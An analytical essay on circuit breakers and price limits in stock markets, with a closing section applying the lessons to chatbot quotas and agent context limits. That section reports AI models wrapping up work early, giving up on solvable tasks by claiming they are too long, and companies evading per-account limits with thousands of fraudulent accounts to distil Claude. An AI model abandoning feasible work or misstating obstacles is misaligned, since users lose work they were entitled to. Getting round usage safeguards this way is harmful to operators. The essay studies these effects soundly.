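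For *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) interviewed traders at the 12 most active brokerage firms and three large groups of mutual funds. Virtually all the firms said that the 550-point trigger had a strong magnet effect. Price movements that day are consistent with this. S&P 500 shares fell by an average of 0.01% a minute in the morning, 0.03% a minute from 1:03 to 2:35, and 0.10% a minute in the last 24 minutes, after trading resumed. Bid-ask spreads in those 24 minutes were about 47% wider than on October 23, two trading days earlier.

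However, the fall didn't speed up steadily as the trigger got closer. The market fell fastest around 3:12, 3:14 and 3:24, and the decline eased just before 3:30. The firms also couldn't tell whether traders had feared the trigger itself or the early end of the trading day. The SEC staff concluded that a single event in such a volatile market can't settle the question.

Evidence for a pull toward the 350-point trigger is weaker. At 1:59 the Dow came within seven points of it, then recovered about 70 points in 11 minutes. Trading volume didn't surge before the index reached the trigger at 2:36. A few firms said institutions had hurried to sell, while several said buyers had pulled back.

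The best evidence of that withdrawal comes from Goldstein and Kavajecz, who examined the New York Stock Exchange's records of standing orders (an early version of their study is *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*). Sifat and Mohamad report that they found buyers canceled an unusual number of orders in the nine minutes before the Dow stopped six points short of the trigger, apparently in the near miss at 1:59. The magnet effect predicts these cancellations, but the price still turned around, so canceled orders don't always carry a market to its limit.

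### China's four days in January 2016

China's main share index, the CSI 300, lost 45% of its value between June and August 2015. In response, regulators introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 1, 2016. A 5% move in the index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day.

On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m., which halted trading for 15 minutes. By 1:33 the index was down 7% and the market closed. On January 7 the index was down 5% at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening, and down 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The trading day had lasted less than half an hour, including the halt. That evening the regulator suspended the circuit breaker, and the index rose 2% the next day.

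Many commentators blamed a magnet effect, which is plausible given the speed of the second fall on each day. Before the first halt on each day, prices in the main CSI 300 futures contract had a standard deviation of about 0.18% a minute, or roughly 0.5% over seven minutes if the moves were random. The further 2% fall on January 4 took less than seven minutes, so it was at least four standard deviations.

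But people also had the 15-minute halt to decide to sell. Over the full 22 minutes, the standard deviation would be about 0.85%, and the fall was less than two and a half times that. Some of the rush after reopening may have been selling that the halt had delayed, not selling in fear of the next trigger. Delayed selling would still count against the circuit breaker, but it wouldn't be a magnet effect.

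The most detailed study is by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. They analyzed minute-by-minute trading in index futures, looking for three forms of magnet effect:

- *A steeper trend.* They found none. Even within the last percentage point above the 5% trigger, futures were about as likely to rise as to fall in the next minute.
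- *Higher ordinary volatility.* Volatility was higher in January than in late December, but it didn't rise significantly as the index approached the trigger.
- *More sudden jumps.* These did become more likely. In the main contract, each percentage point that the index moved toward the trigger raised the chance of a jump in the next minute by about 1.2 points, compared with an average chance of 1.6%.

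They found no such link between distance and jumps in an earlier period, when the index moved far enough to have triggered a halt but no circuit breaker existed. Demand for immediate trades also rose as a halt approached, while the supply of standing orders hardly changed, which looks more like sellers hurrying than buyers withdrawing.

The result on jumps is fragile. It rests on ten jumps in the main contract, very few for a model with 15 explanatory variables, and it wasn't statistically clear in one of the other two contracts Jian and colleagues tested. They also left out each day's trading after the index first fell 5%, because a halt had just interrupted it. Their study therefore doesn't cover the falls from 5% to 7%, which had convinced so many people that the trigger was pulling prices down.

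Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, found a magnet effect in both the market index and individual shares. A small group of shares rose to their own upper price limits during the collapse. For these shares, by one measure, the pull of the upper limit was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of the circuit breaker's trigger. One possible explanation is that people who wanted the shares hurried to buy them before the whole market closed.

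Wang, Xu and Zhang (2019) also blamed the circuit breaker, according to Sifat and Mohamad. They found that it failed to relieve selling pressure and worsened the imbalance between buy and sell orders in individual shares. But Hao (2016) compared the same episode with trading that the circuit breaker didn't affect and found no magnet effect.

Jian and colleagues argue that no major economic news explains the falls, which would leave the new rule as the main difference from December. Guillaumie and colleagues describe a market that was already under stress when the rule arrived, and suggest that fear of the published trigger may have added to the decline. The episode shows that this circuit breaker failed to stop a fall, but four trading days are too few to establish how much of the fall it caused.

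### Traders who hold back

Brogaard and Roshak had a better comparison because the SEC introduced the five-minute single-stock pauses of 2010 for one part of the market at a time. They studied extreme price moves in the 2,000 largest companies, using the shares that didn't yet have the rule as the comparison group. Their method was difference-in-differences, which Li and Yao also used for March 2020.

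Brogaard and Roshak found no magnet effect. Extreme moves became less frequent and less severe where the rule applied, which they attribute to well-informed traders holding back. Suppose an investor knows that a share trading at $92 is worth only $85, and that trading will pause at $90. If her selling triggers the pause, she has to wait while others learn what she knows. She therefore sells less as the price nears $90. With fewer violent moves to fear, dealers become more willing to buy and sell.

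When an investor holds back, the price takes longer to reflect what the investor knows, but this counteracts the rush in Subrahmanyam's model, where people have to sell before a deadline. Both kinds of trader can be present in the same market, and the price may move faster or slower depending on which kind dominates.

Sifat and Mohamad's table lists Hautsch and Horvath's study of similar pauses on Nasdaq among the positive results. I give Brogaard and Roshak's answer more weight on this point because they could compare shares with and without the rule at the same time, while Hautsch and Horvath had to compare different years.

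Blair and Janzen (2020) applied the same method to four wheat futures markets. Tighter price limits made extreme moves less likely, which fits the idea of holding back, but the reduction was only about 0.008%, compared with an overall rate of 1.11%. This result is mainly useful as evidence against a strong magnet effect.

Volatility interruptions in Europe show a similar pattern. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 of them on two major exchanges, in Germany and Spain. Trading activity, volatility and the use of aggressive orders all slowed as prices neared the trigger. Before interruptions that followed a fall, prices began to reverse. The results were similar whether high-speed computer trading was heavy or light.

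The sample is large, but the way many of these interruptions start may partly explain the result. European exchanges often compare each possible trade with the last one, so a single mistaken order or sudden news can interrupt trading in a quiet market before anyone has time to rush toward the limit. Clapham's findings are therefore strong evidence against a gradual build-up before short interruptions, but weaker evidence about a market that falls gradually toward a well-known trigger over an afternoon.

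### When a limit seems to pull

The clearest warnings come from markets in which one halt left the price close to a trigger for a much longer one.

| Episode | Triggers | Trading time from reopening to the next trigger |
|---|---|---|
| United States, October 27, 1997 | 4.5% and 7.1% | 24 minutes |
| China, January 4, 2016 | 5% and 7% | Less than 7 minutes |
| China, January 7, 2016 | 5% and 7% | About 1 minute |
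| United States, four days in March 2020 | 7% and 13% | Never reached it |

A narrow gap is easier to cross even without a magnet effect, so the table can't show that the gap caused the rush. But a narrow gap also gives people less time to think after reopening, and they can see from it that the market may soon close again. A wide gap has little downside by comparison, because trading continues for longer.

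The length of the stop probably matters at least as much. Brogaard and Roshak found no magnet effect before five-minute pauses in American shares, and Clapham found none before similarly brief interruptions in Europe. Tooma found clear evidence of one in Egypt, where reaching the limit ended the day's trading. In 1997, too, the signs were stronger before the closure than before the half-hour halt. Likewise, students in the laboratory markets hurried to trade before a closure but not before a 30-second halt.

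American regulators drew a similar lesson from 1997. In April 1998 they approved triggers of 10%, 20% and 30%, and a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. no longer stopped trading. They had also noticed that triggers set in points amounted to much smaller percentage falls as the market rose. In 1988, a 250-point fall in the Dow was about 12%. By 1997, even the higher 350-point trigger was only 4.5%, a fall that had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945.

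Guillaumie and colleagues found no clear evidence in favor of either publishing or hiding the trigger for a halt. About half of the European exchanges they reviewed don't publish their thresholds. Traders can't rush to get ahead of a halt if they don't know where it will occur, but Clapham found the same slowdown before published and hidden triggers. Secrecy can also discourage buyers, especially if they don't know how long a halt will last. For halts of a few minutes, there may be hardly any rush for secrecy to prevent. Whether secrecy would help before a day-long closure is still unknown, because the closures in China and the United States had published triggers.

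Finally, the effect depends on who is trading. Many of the positive results come from Asian markets with price limits, which regulators often adopt to protect large numbers of inexperienced investors. Wan and colleagues infer that institutions and professional individuals helped cool Chinese shares near their limits. In 1997, some American firms that traded by computer model told the SEC that the approaching triggers hadn't made them sell more, because their models didn't account for circuit breakers and the firms couldn't change the models in one afternoon. Firms that have had years to prepare might behave differently.

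Forces other than fear can also draw a price to its limit. Cho and colleagues (2003) found that Taiwanese shares sped up strongly toward their upper limits but only weakly toward their lower ones, the reverse of what one would expect if frightened sellers were the main cause. In *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017) found that large investors may cause such rises on purpose, pushing a share up to its limit and selling it at a profit the next day.

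## Where trading goes during a halt, and how traders exploit the rules

A large company's shares usually trade on several exchanges, so when one exchange halts trading in them, a worried investor can often sell on another. In Subrahmanyam's 1994 model, traders leave the halted main market for a smaller one, where their orders make prices swing more. If this were common, a halt would often move panic selling to a market less able to absorb it.

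### Trading on other exchanges

The opposite happened in Europe. Guillaumie and colleagues followed the same shares on several exchanges during the halts of 2016. When the main market halted a share, trading on smaller markets nearly stopped, even though they stayed open. Traders there canceled more than twice as many orders as they placed, and the typical bid-ask spread widened from 40 basis points to 110, or from €0.40 to €1.10 on a €100 share. Volatility on the smaller markets fell by about 70% because most investors had stopped trading while they waited for the main market to set a new price.

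In *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?*, Clapham, Gomber and Panz found the same pattern in Germany. They studied 2,337 volatility interruptions on Xetra, the main German trading system, between 2011 and 2015. Xetra's three largest rivals had no circuit breakers. During an interruption, their combined turnover per minute fell by 86% and their spreads roughly quadrupled. Xetra's share of all trading rose from 66% to 79%, because many investors took part in the auction that ended the interruption.

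High-speed trading firms are part of the explanation. Such a firm might sell a share on one exchange and buy it back on another a moment later. When Xetra switches to an auction, the firm loses its best guide to the price and the easiest place to undo a trade, so trading elsewhere becomes riskier.

These interruptions lasted only two to two and a half minutes, so investors lost little by waiting. But when the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) stopped all trading for 3 hours and 38 minutes on July 8, 2015, investors traded elsewhere. According to the SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016), trading in NYSE-listed stocks totaled $87.3 billion that day, well within the usual range. Average spreads in those stocks widened by 47% around the start of the suspension, compared with less than 2% for Nasdaq-listed stocks.

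No price move had triggered this halt, so it was not a circuit breaker, and investors had less reason to doubt what shares were worth. They also had other prices to rely on. In the first seven months of 2015, Nasdaq offered the best available price for NYSE-listed stocks more than 60% of the time, compared with just over 70% for the NYSE itself.

Delayed openings are closer to a circuit breaker. The NYSE used them when buy and sell orders for a stock were badly out of balance. Chakrabarty, Corwin and Panayides (2011), in *When a halt is not a halt*, found that trades on other venues during these delays helped reveal what the stock was worth and improved trading once the stock opened on the NYSE. But volatility and trading costs on those other venues were extremely high.

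An older study of NYSE halts, by Fabozzi and Ma (1988), found a mix of these effects. According to Clapham and colleagues, off-exchange trading declined during the halts, but its prices became more volatile.

Displacement causes much less trouble in the other direction. When a smaller European market halted a share, orders on the main market rose by 28%. Spreads there didn't change, and volatility rose only slightly. The main market could absorb the extra orders because most investors already looked there for a price.

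### Related shares and funds

A halt can also affect securities that aren't halted. On November 22, 2016, false news about the earnings of Vinci, a French construction company, sent its shares down 19% in seven minutes. They recovered within another six, and the Paris exchange halted them three times during the fall and recovery. Eiffage, a competitor, fell about 3% although the news had nothing to do with it. According to Guillaumie and colleagues, trading in Eiffage picked up while Vinci was halted, probably because speculators were betting on Vinci's reopening price.

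But investors might have sold Eiffage even if Vinci had never stopped trading. A 19% fall in one construction company's shares is a reason to worry about another, at least until investors learn the news is false. It is therefore hard to tell how much of a spillover comes from the halt and how much from the price move that caused it.

In *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, Cui and Gozluklu look for this kind of spillover after American single-stock halts. They link it to momentum trading, which follows recent price moves, and to pairs trading, which bets on the gap between the prices of two similar companies. For example, a pairs trader who has bought Vinci and sold Eiffage can adjust only the Eiffage half of her bet if the exchange halts Vinci. Her trades, and those of others in the same position, can make Eiffage more volatile.

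Brugler and Linton found a more favorable result in London data for July and August 2011, when halts seemed to protect other shares in a falling market. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a halt might stop bad trading conditions from spreading in general while still drawing speculators into a few close competitors.

Market-wide halts raise a similar problem when one company has two kinds of shares. Some Chinese companies issue A shares, originally open only to domestic investors, and B shares, originally open only to foreigners. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied spillovers between the two markets on January 4 and 7, 2016, and concluded that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility and speculation. The evidence comes from only those two days, when the market was already falling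 fast.

Exchange-traded funds are especially sensitive to missing prices. Each fund holds a collection of shares, and dealers keep the fund's own share price close to the value of those holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. On the morning of August 24, 2015, American stocks opened sharply lower, and delayed openings and halts left many of them without a current price. Dealers couldn't be sure what the funds were worth or easily offset their risk, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. Those falls triggered halts in the funds too. Each halt may have been reasonable for the security it covered, but together the halts removed prices that dealers needed to trade other securities.

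### Futures and shares in March 2020

Stock and futures traders also depend on each other's prices. In March 2020, the overnight limit on S&P 500 futures was 5%, tighter than the 7% trigger for stocks.

Suppose overnight news convinces investors that stocks are worth 9% less. Once futures have fallen by the 5% limit, they can't trade any lower, so their price can't reflect the remaining four percentage points. Some people who couldn't sell futures will sell stocks when the stock market opens at 9:30 a.m. The overnight limit therefore delays part of the fall until the first minutes of stock trading.

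To bring the rules closer together, the futures exchange could widen its limit or the stock exchanges could lower their trigger to 5%. The futures exchange widened its limit to 7% that October, as an industry task force had recommended. In its 2021 report, the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group opposed lowering the stock trigger because earlier triggers had proved too tight.

The wider limit solves only part of the problem. If investors expect a 12% fall, futures will still stop at 7%, and the stock market will probably hit its own trigger soon after opening. The other change made that October, reopening futures five minutes before stocks, may be more useful. Coordinating the two markets here means reopening them in a sensible order rather than simultaneously.

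### Volatility pushed into later days

A price limit can push trading to another day. If bad news makes a share worth 15% less and the daily limit is 10%, the price can't fall the rest of the way until the next day, and many people who want to sell have to wait until then.

Kim and Rhee (1997) looked for this effect on the Tokyo Stock Exchange by comparing shares that had reached their daily limit with shares that had come close. The shares that reached the limit stayed volatile for longer, were more likely to keep moving in the same direction, and traded more heavily the next day.

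The comparison probably exaggerates the harm. A share that rose 9% under a 10% limit moved as far as traders wanted that day, but one that stopped at 10% might otherwise have risen 11% or 30%. The shares that hit the limit therefore include companies with much bigger news, which can cause days of heavy trading with or without a limit.

A better test comes from ChiNext, a Chinese stock market for younger companies, which widened its daily price limit from 10% to 20% on August 24, 2020. Qi's *Effectiveness of price limits* compares trading before and after the change. The results support the view that limits delay price adjustment, push volatility into later days and interfere with trading, particularly when prices fall. But the comparison can't fully separate the effects of the wider limit from those of everything else that changed in 2020.

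*Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017) gives detailed figures from Shanghai and Shenzhen for 2012 to 2015, when ordinary shares had a 10% limit. The table shows what happened after a share closed at its limit or just short of it. The returns are averages relative to similar companies, measured from the closing price on the day of the large move.

| Day's result | By the next opening | By the end of the second day | From the third day to the 120th |
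|---|---|---|---|
| Closed at the upper limit | +2.4% | +2.6% | −3.8% |
| Rose 9% to 10% | −0.5% | −0.7% | −3.0% |
| Closed at the lower limit | −1.1% | −1.7% | +3.3% |
| Fell 9% to 10% | 0.0% | +0.2% | +1.7% |

After closing at the lower limit, shares fell by another 1.7% over two days, then more than recovered. Even after a night to calm down, investors on average kept selling, and sold too much. Shares that had fallen nearly as much without reaching the limit didn't keep falling. As in Tokyo, some of this difference may be due to worse news about the shares that reached the limit, rather than the limit itself.

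After a large rise, shares tended to lose value over the following months whether or not they had reached the limit. But they jumped at the next opening only if they had closed at the limit, so anyone who bought just before that close could expect to sell at a profit the next morning.

### Pushing a share to its limit

The jump gives speculators a reason to push shares up to the limit. Suppose good news justifies an 8% rise, from 10 yuan a share to 10.80. Speculators keep buying until the share closes at the 11-yuan limit. Other investors can't tell why it stopped there, and many assume the news was worth more than 10%. They buy the next morning, when such a share would open at about 11.27 yuan on average, and the speculators sell to them.

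Speculators don't need to plan this together, because everyone can see when a large rise during the day has brought a share near its limit. News coverage of shares at the limit then brings in more buyers. Chen and colleagues cite Seasholes and Wu (2007), who found that such coverage attracted inexperienced investors and that some shrewder traders bought on the limit day to sell to them the next day.

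Chen and colleagues obtained account records from the Shenzhen exchange to see who was buying and selling. They put institutions in one group and divided individuals into five groups by the average value of their shares in the previous year. Individuals in the wealthiest group each held more than 10 million yuan.

On days when a share closed at its upper limit, this wealthiest group bought a net 0.69% of the company's tradable shares. The next day it sold 0.51%, about three-quarters of what it had bought. Of the accounts in the group, 83.6% bought on the limit day and sold on the next, compared with fewer than 20% of those with 5 million to 10 million yuan. As a group, investors with less than 5 million yuan sold on the limit day and bought on the next. Institutions were net buyers on both days.

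The more the wealthiest group bought on the limit day, the worse the share did afterward. At the group's average level of buying, this effect was about 2.3% over the next 120 trading days. But shares the group bought on ordinary days tended to do well. These investors seem to have been skilled at choosing shares, which makes it less likely that they bought at the limit by mistake.

Large investors didn't profit from the lower limit in the same way. They would have had to borrow shares, sell them to drive the price down, and buy them back at a lower price the next day. Selling borrowed shares was difficult and expensive in China at the time. When a share closed at its lower limit, the wealthiest group sold that day and sold a little more the next day. This fits the stronger pull toward the upper limit that Cho and colleagues found in Taiwan.

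The records don't show why people traded. Some large investors may have reacted quickly to good news and taken their profits the next day, without intending to move the price. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for a case where the limit changed while the news about a company stayed the same.

Researchers studied 119 Shenzhen companies that received a "special treatment" label, usually after two years of losses. The label cuts the daily price limit from 10% to 5%. Investors can predict the label from the company's earnings two or three months ahead, so the main change when it arrives is the tighter limit.

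Before the label, when one of these shares rose more than 5% in a day, the wealthiest group bought 0.11% of the tradable shares that day and slightly more the next. After the label, when a share reached its 5% limit, the group bought 0.15% and sold 0.05% the next day. The opening return the next morning was 1.6 percentage points higher than after the rises before the label. Daily gains of more than 4% also became more common, although the tighter limit was meant to restrain them.

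This is good evidence that the limit encourages the strategy, because the same group changed its behavior in the same companies. It is weaker evidence of how much harm the strategy does. From the 11th day to the 120th, returns were 17.4 percentage points lower than after similar days before the label. That difference seems too large to blame on people who had bought 0.15% of the shares. Before the label, rises above 5% could be as large as 10%, so the two sets of days aren't quite alike. Institutions also went from buying after large gains to selling, so the limit wasn't the only thing that changed.

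How researchers identify large investors also matters. Darby, Zhang and Zhang (2019), in *Institutional trading in volatile markets*, used the largest trades as a stand-in for institutional trading in China from 2010 to 2017. They concluded that institutions consistently destabilize the market on days of extreme price moves, though they warn that daily price limits complicate this finding. In the Shenzhen account records, wealthy individuals showed the clearest pattern of buying at the limit and selling the next day. Large trades can come from either group, so a regulator who relied on trade size alone might blame the wrong one.

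A wider limit should make the strategy harder, because speculators have to push the price further and fewer stocks get near the limit. An exchange could also cap prices for minutes rather than until the next day, which would leave less time for news of the rise to attract buyers. Neither change would stop ordinary manipulation, such as the false report about Vinci.

### When exchanges should stop together

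Supporters of coordinated halts argue that they treat all exchanges equally and keep volatility from moving to markets that stay open. Opponents argue that reopening several markets together is difficult and that coordination sacrifices rules suited to each market. Clapham and colleagues think coordination isn't essential in Europe, because during a halt investors already behave as though the other exchanges had stopped too.

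That could change if the main market lost its lead. Xetra's share of trading in large German companies fell from 69% in early 2011 to 61.5% in late 2015, though traders still left rival exchanges when Xetra interrupted trading. If investors came to trust prices elsewhere, as American investors could in July 2015, they would have less reason to wait. Guillaumie and colleagues warn that a halt on one exchange might then push trading to another and trigger a second halt there. The case for coordination is therefore strongest when several exchanges help set the price, or when a halt lasts long enough to make waiting expensive.

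Coordination can also be useful for securities whose prices depend on each other. In a 2016 survey, 15 of the exchanges that responded ran markets in both shares and derivatives, such as futures, and six of those coordinated halts between the two. A coordinated halt protects dealers from having to price a future on a share that isn't trading, but it also prevents investors from using the future to limit their losses.

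The greatest drawback of stopping every exchange together is that a problem on a small market would close a large one that is working well. In the data Guillaumie and colleagues used to compare exchanges, 1,328 of 3,509 halts, or 38%, began on a smaller market. The main market handled the displaced orders without wider spreads, so stopping it as well would have done more harm than good. A rule that let a halt on the main market stop the smaller ones, but not the other way round, would avoid this. Even then, investors would lose the trades on other venues that helped reveal prices during New York's delayed openings.

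## Whether the same side effects appear with chatbots and agents

Traders who know a limit exists can rush to trade before a halt, move to another exchange or exploit the rules. Chatbot users often know their limits too, and some AI models react to signs that their context window is filling up. There is much less evidence on how these users and models respond than on how traders do, and a good deal of it is anecdotal.

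### Models that cut work short

The closest thing to a magnet effect comes from AI agents. In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported that the model managed its context in unusual ways. According to the summary of that report in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025), the model tracked the length of its context and summarized aggressively near the end. *The model that learned to worry* (fischerafael) reports that it also took shortcuts and finished tasks too early. Its estimates of the remaining space were precise but consistently too low.

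Cognition stopped the rushing by turning on a window of a million tokens and using only the first 200,000. This was like a stock exchange halting trading at the same point as before while publishing a much more distant trigger.

Developers call this behavior "context anxiety", though the term doesn't necessarily mean the model feels anything. Anthropic saw it in the same model and eliminated it with full resets, which were mostly unnecessary for the next model.

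Those are engineers' accounts of one model. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. Every solution fit within the models' limits, including the longest at 4,095 moves, but models often gave up and wrote that the task was too long. This accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Sonnet 4.5 is the model that rushed in Devin, so the behavior probably depends on the task and the surrounding software as well as the model.

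Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when a model's reasoning contained such worries, after controlling for the model and puzzle size. Correct answers were also 54% longer, which isn't what hurrying would produce. Igbinedion and colleagues think the models gave up because they overestimated how much text they needed. But the researchers asked for the estimates only after each attempt, so the estimates can't show why the models gave up.

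Training can reduce the problem. The researchers retrained GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such worries. On five-disk puzzles, which they had left out of the training, the share of attempts showing the behavior fell from 28% to 12%. Accuracy rose from 77% to 83%, a gain of only two puzzles out of 30.

Newer models still react to a nearly full context. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let four models decide when to summarize their own history, and warned them when space was running out. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded to the first warning by giving its final answer. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually summarized and carried on. On document research with tight budgets, Opus scored lower than when the software summarized for it, though finishing early can be sensible when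 the limit is real.

Some models also summarized far too early when they weren't told to wait. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, Kimi typically made its first summary when the context was 29% full, and Opus when it was 16% full. When instructed to wait until 85%, Kimi typically made its first summary at 84%. At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about eight points lower without the instruction than when the software handled the summaries. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss.

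A limit can therefore spoil an agent's work before the agent reaches it, but this is only half of a magnet effect. Traders who sell early push the price toward its trigger and give others a reason to sell, whereas a model that wraps up early stays short of its limit and affects no other conversation. These studies measured unfinished or inaccurate work, not harmful replies.

An operator could avoid the problem by having the software count turns without telling the model. But an agent with no warning can't write a handoff before the reset. A late warning, or an instruction like the one Devoto and colleagues used, may be a reasonable compromise.

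Agents can also give up when they hit a limit, even if they only need to wait. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five OpenAI models in 24 situations in which a tool refused a request because of a rate limit. The agents failed to recover in 94% of trials when the error message contained only an instruction to wait before retrying, but recovered in 88% when it specified a wait of a few seconds and named the call to repeat. An emergency rate limit with a vague message could end much more useful work than the operator intended.

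### People near a quota

No one seems to have published a measurement of whether people send messages faster as a quota runs out, but a few people describe doing something similar. In the forum thread *Extremely Frustrated with Claude Usage Limit Reset*, a subscriber moving to a cheaper plan started some big tasks to use up the old allowance. *Claude’s (Weekly) Limits* describes its writer's former habit of setting alarms to get back to work as soon as a five-hour limit reset.

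Other people ration their use. *I Just Need GPT to Refine My Prompts* (2026) observed people using an AI tool for 3D modeling that charged credits for each attempt. Some tried fewer ideas than they otherwise might have, and one explained, "I don't wanna waste my credits." Whether people hurry or ration may depend on whether their unused allowance expires.

The person with the alarms also noticed that long chats used up the allowance faster, probably because the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds one unit of text, the model reads 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 units in a 50-turn session, but only 150 in ten sessions of five turns. A quota that counts text instead of messages therefore gives people a reason to start new sessions, which partly achieves what a conversation cap does without forcing anyone to stop. The incentive is weaker if the operator counts text the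 system has already processed at a lower rate.

### Where restricted use goes

Starting a new session is the easiest way to move, and some people do it even without a cap. According to *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), Reddit users recommend a temporary chat, a fresh account or a second AI model to get a more objective answer. These precautions are sensible, but they appeal to people who already suspect that the chatbot is flattering them, and someone who believes the flattery has no reason to take them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some ChatGPT users who were tired of its constant agreement left for a competitor.

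Software can make the switch automatically. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes how an agent program should switch to a backup model when a usage limit runs out, label the backup's replies, and return to the original model once the limit resets. This could protect the user better than a pause if only the original model has the fault, but if the backup is worse, the limit puts the user at greater risk.

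People can also shift their use to another time of day. oldeucryptoboi reports that Anthropic made its five-hour allowance run out faster during weekday peak hours and advised subscribers to move heavy background jobs to other times. This spreads the load on the computers, but the model still does the same work with the same faults.

Displacement to other companies is the most worrying kind. After Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18, small competitors went looking for those users, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). Dennis Colley, who launched a service called HereHaven, said he was trying to profit from people leaving Character.AI and that his core users were roughly 16 to 25. Minh Luong said users from Character.AI communities came to his platform, OpenCharacter, "almost immediately". Many of these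 small services check age only with a tickbox, and some developers can read users' private chats.

The Bureau's reporting shows that some users moved to other services, but not how many. Even a fairly small movement can cancel a limit's benefit. If harmful replies are three times as common on the new service, the limit increases total harm once more than a third of the turns it prevents take place there instead. Models can differ by much more than a factor of three. In the tests on conversations with delusional users, the worst model endorsed delusions about 50 times as often as the best.

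A sudden cutoff can also hurt people who don't go elsewhere. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that a model had classified as probably written by teenagers. One writer described losing an app that had helped with their mental health. Another had stopped using a service because it asked for a face scan to verify age. Some accepted that younger users needed limits but wanted them to target sexual content, not end all conversation. Posts like these can't show how common such reactions are.

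*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) recommends letting people reach a natural stopping point and save the state of the conversation. This would make a cap easier on users but a reset less effective, because the saved conversation could be resumed.

Per-account limits work poorly against an organization that can open thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI companies that broke its rules by collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. They made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 700 per account on average. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Many prompts seemed harmless individually, so Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts. An emergency rate limit would need similar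 monitoring to restrain a determined organization.

### China's limits on young gamers

The best study of a hard time limit on people concerns video games. From November 2019, China required game companies to limit players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and to shut them out between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined seven billion hours of play from the 11 weeks before the rule and the 11 weeks after. The data came from about 2.4 billion player profiles in games made with Unity, a popular set of development tools.

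Zendle and colleagues defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. On average, 0.77% of profiles played that heavily in a given week before the rule and 0.88% afterward. They don't conclude that the rule backfired, because the rise was far below the threshold they had set in advance for a meaningful change, and heavy play rose even more in several other countries, including Sweden and Poland. They also followed 10,000 profiles through all 22 weeks and again found no reduction. Heavy play didn't fall after China tightened the rule in 2021, either.

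The main gap is that the data don't include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time in its games in September 2020. If they also made up 6.4% of the heavy players in the Unity data, ending all heavy play by minors would have lowered the overall rate only from 0.77% to about 0.72%, a smaller change than the ordinary variation from week to week. The minors' share may have been larger before the rule, but we still can't tell from the study whether the rule worked on them.

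Unity's data could also be misleading because they come mainly from smaller developers, which may have enforced the rule less strictly than Tencent. If teenagers moved from Tencent's games to smaller developers' games, the rule would look ineffective in these data even if it worked at Tencent. Teenagers could also have borrowed an adult's account. New game installations fell from about 127 million a week to 119 million, which is evidence against a rush to open new accounts but not against borrowing.

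The study is therefore a good reason not to assume that a time limit reduces use, but it is weak evidence that such limits fail. A chatbot company could get better evidence from its own records, which may include users' ages and would show what the model wrote. It would still need information from other companies to find out where its users went.

### Following the letter of the rule

Speculators in China profited from price limits because other investors misread shares that had hit their limit. Conversation caps offer no similar profit. Users who game a cap want to continue, or to meet a requirement with as little effort as possible.

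Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, ran into the second problem while designing obstacles to make people think more before relying on a chatbot. One obstacle required prompts of at least 20 words. Early testing showed that users could easily reach the minimum with filler, so the researchers had to make the software reject repeated text. In the main study, 24 people tried six kinds of obstacle, all of which made tasks slower and more laborious. This is a mild case, but it shows why a rule that counts words or turns can fail to achieve its purpose.

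Some harmful requests need no long conversation, so a cap on turns does not bound them.

### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

A conversation cap stops one person rather than everyone at once, as a market halt does. There is less reason to expect a magnet effect with caps, because one person's messages don't bring anyone else closer to a cap. Caps also lack the benefit that Greenwald and Stein described, because there are no hesitant buyers for a pause to bring back.

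Displacement is a bigger concern with chatbots than with stock exchanges. When Germany's main exchange interrupted trading, most investors on other exchanges waited because they relied on its prices. A person cut off by one chatbot doesn't need its replies to start talking to another, so the reassuring European results are weak evidence about chatbots.

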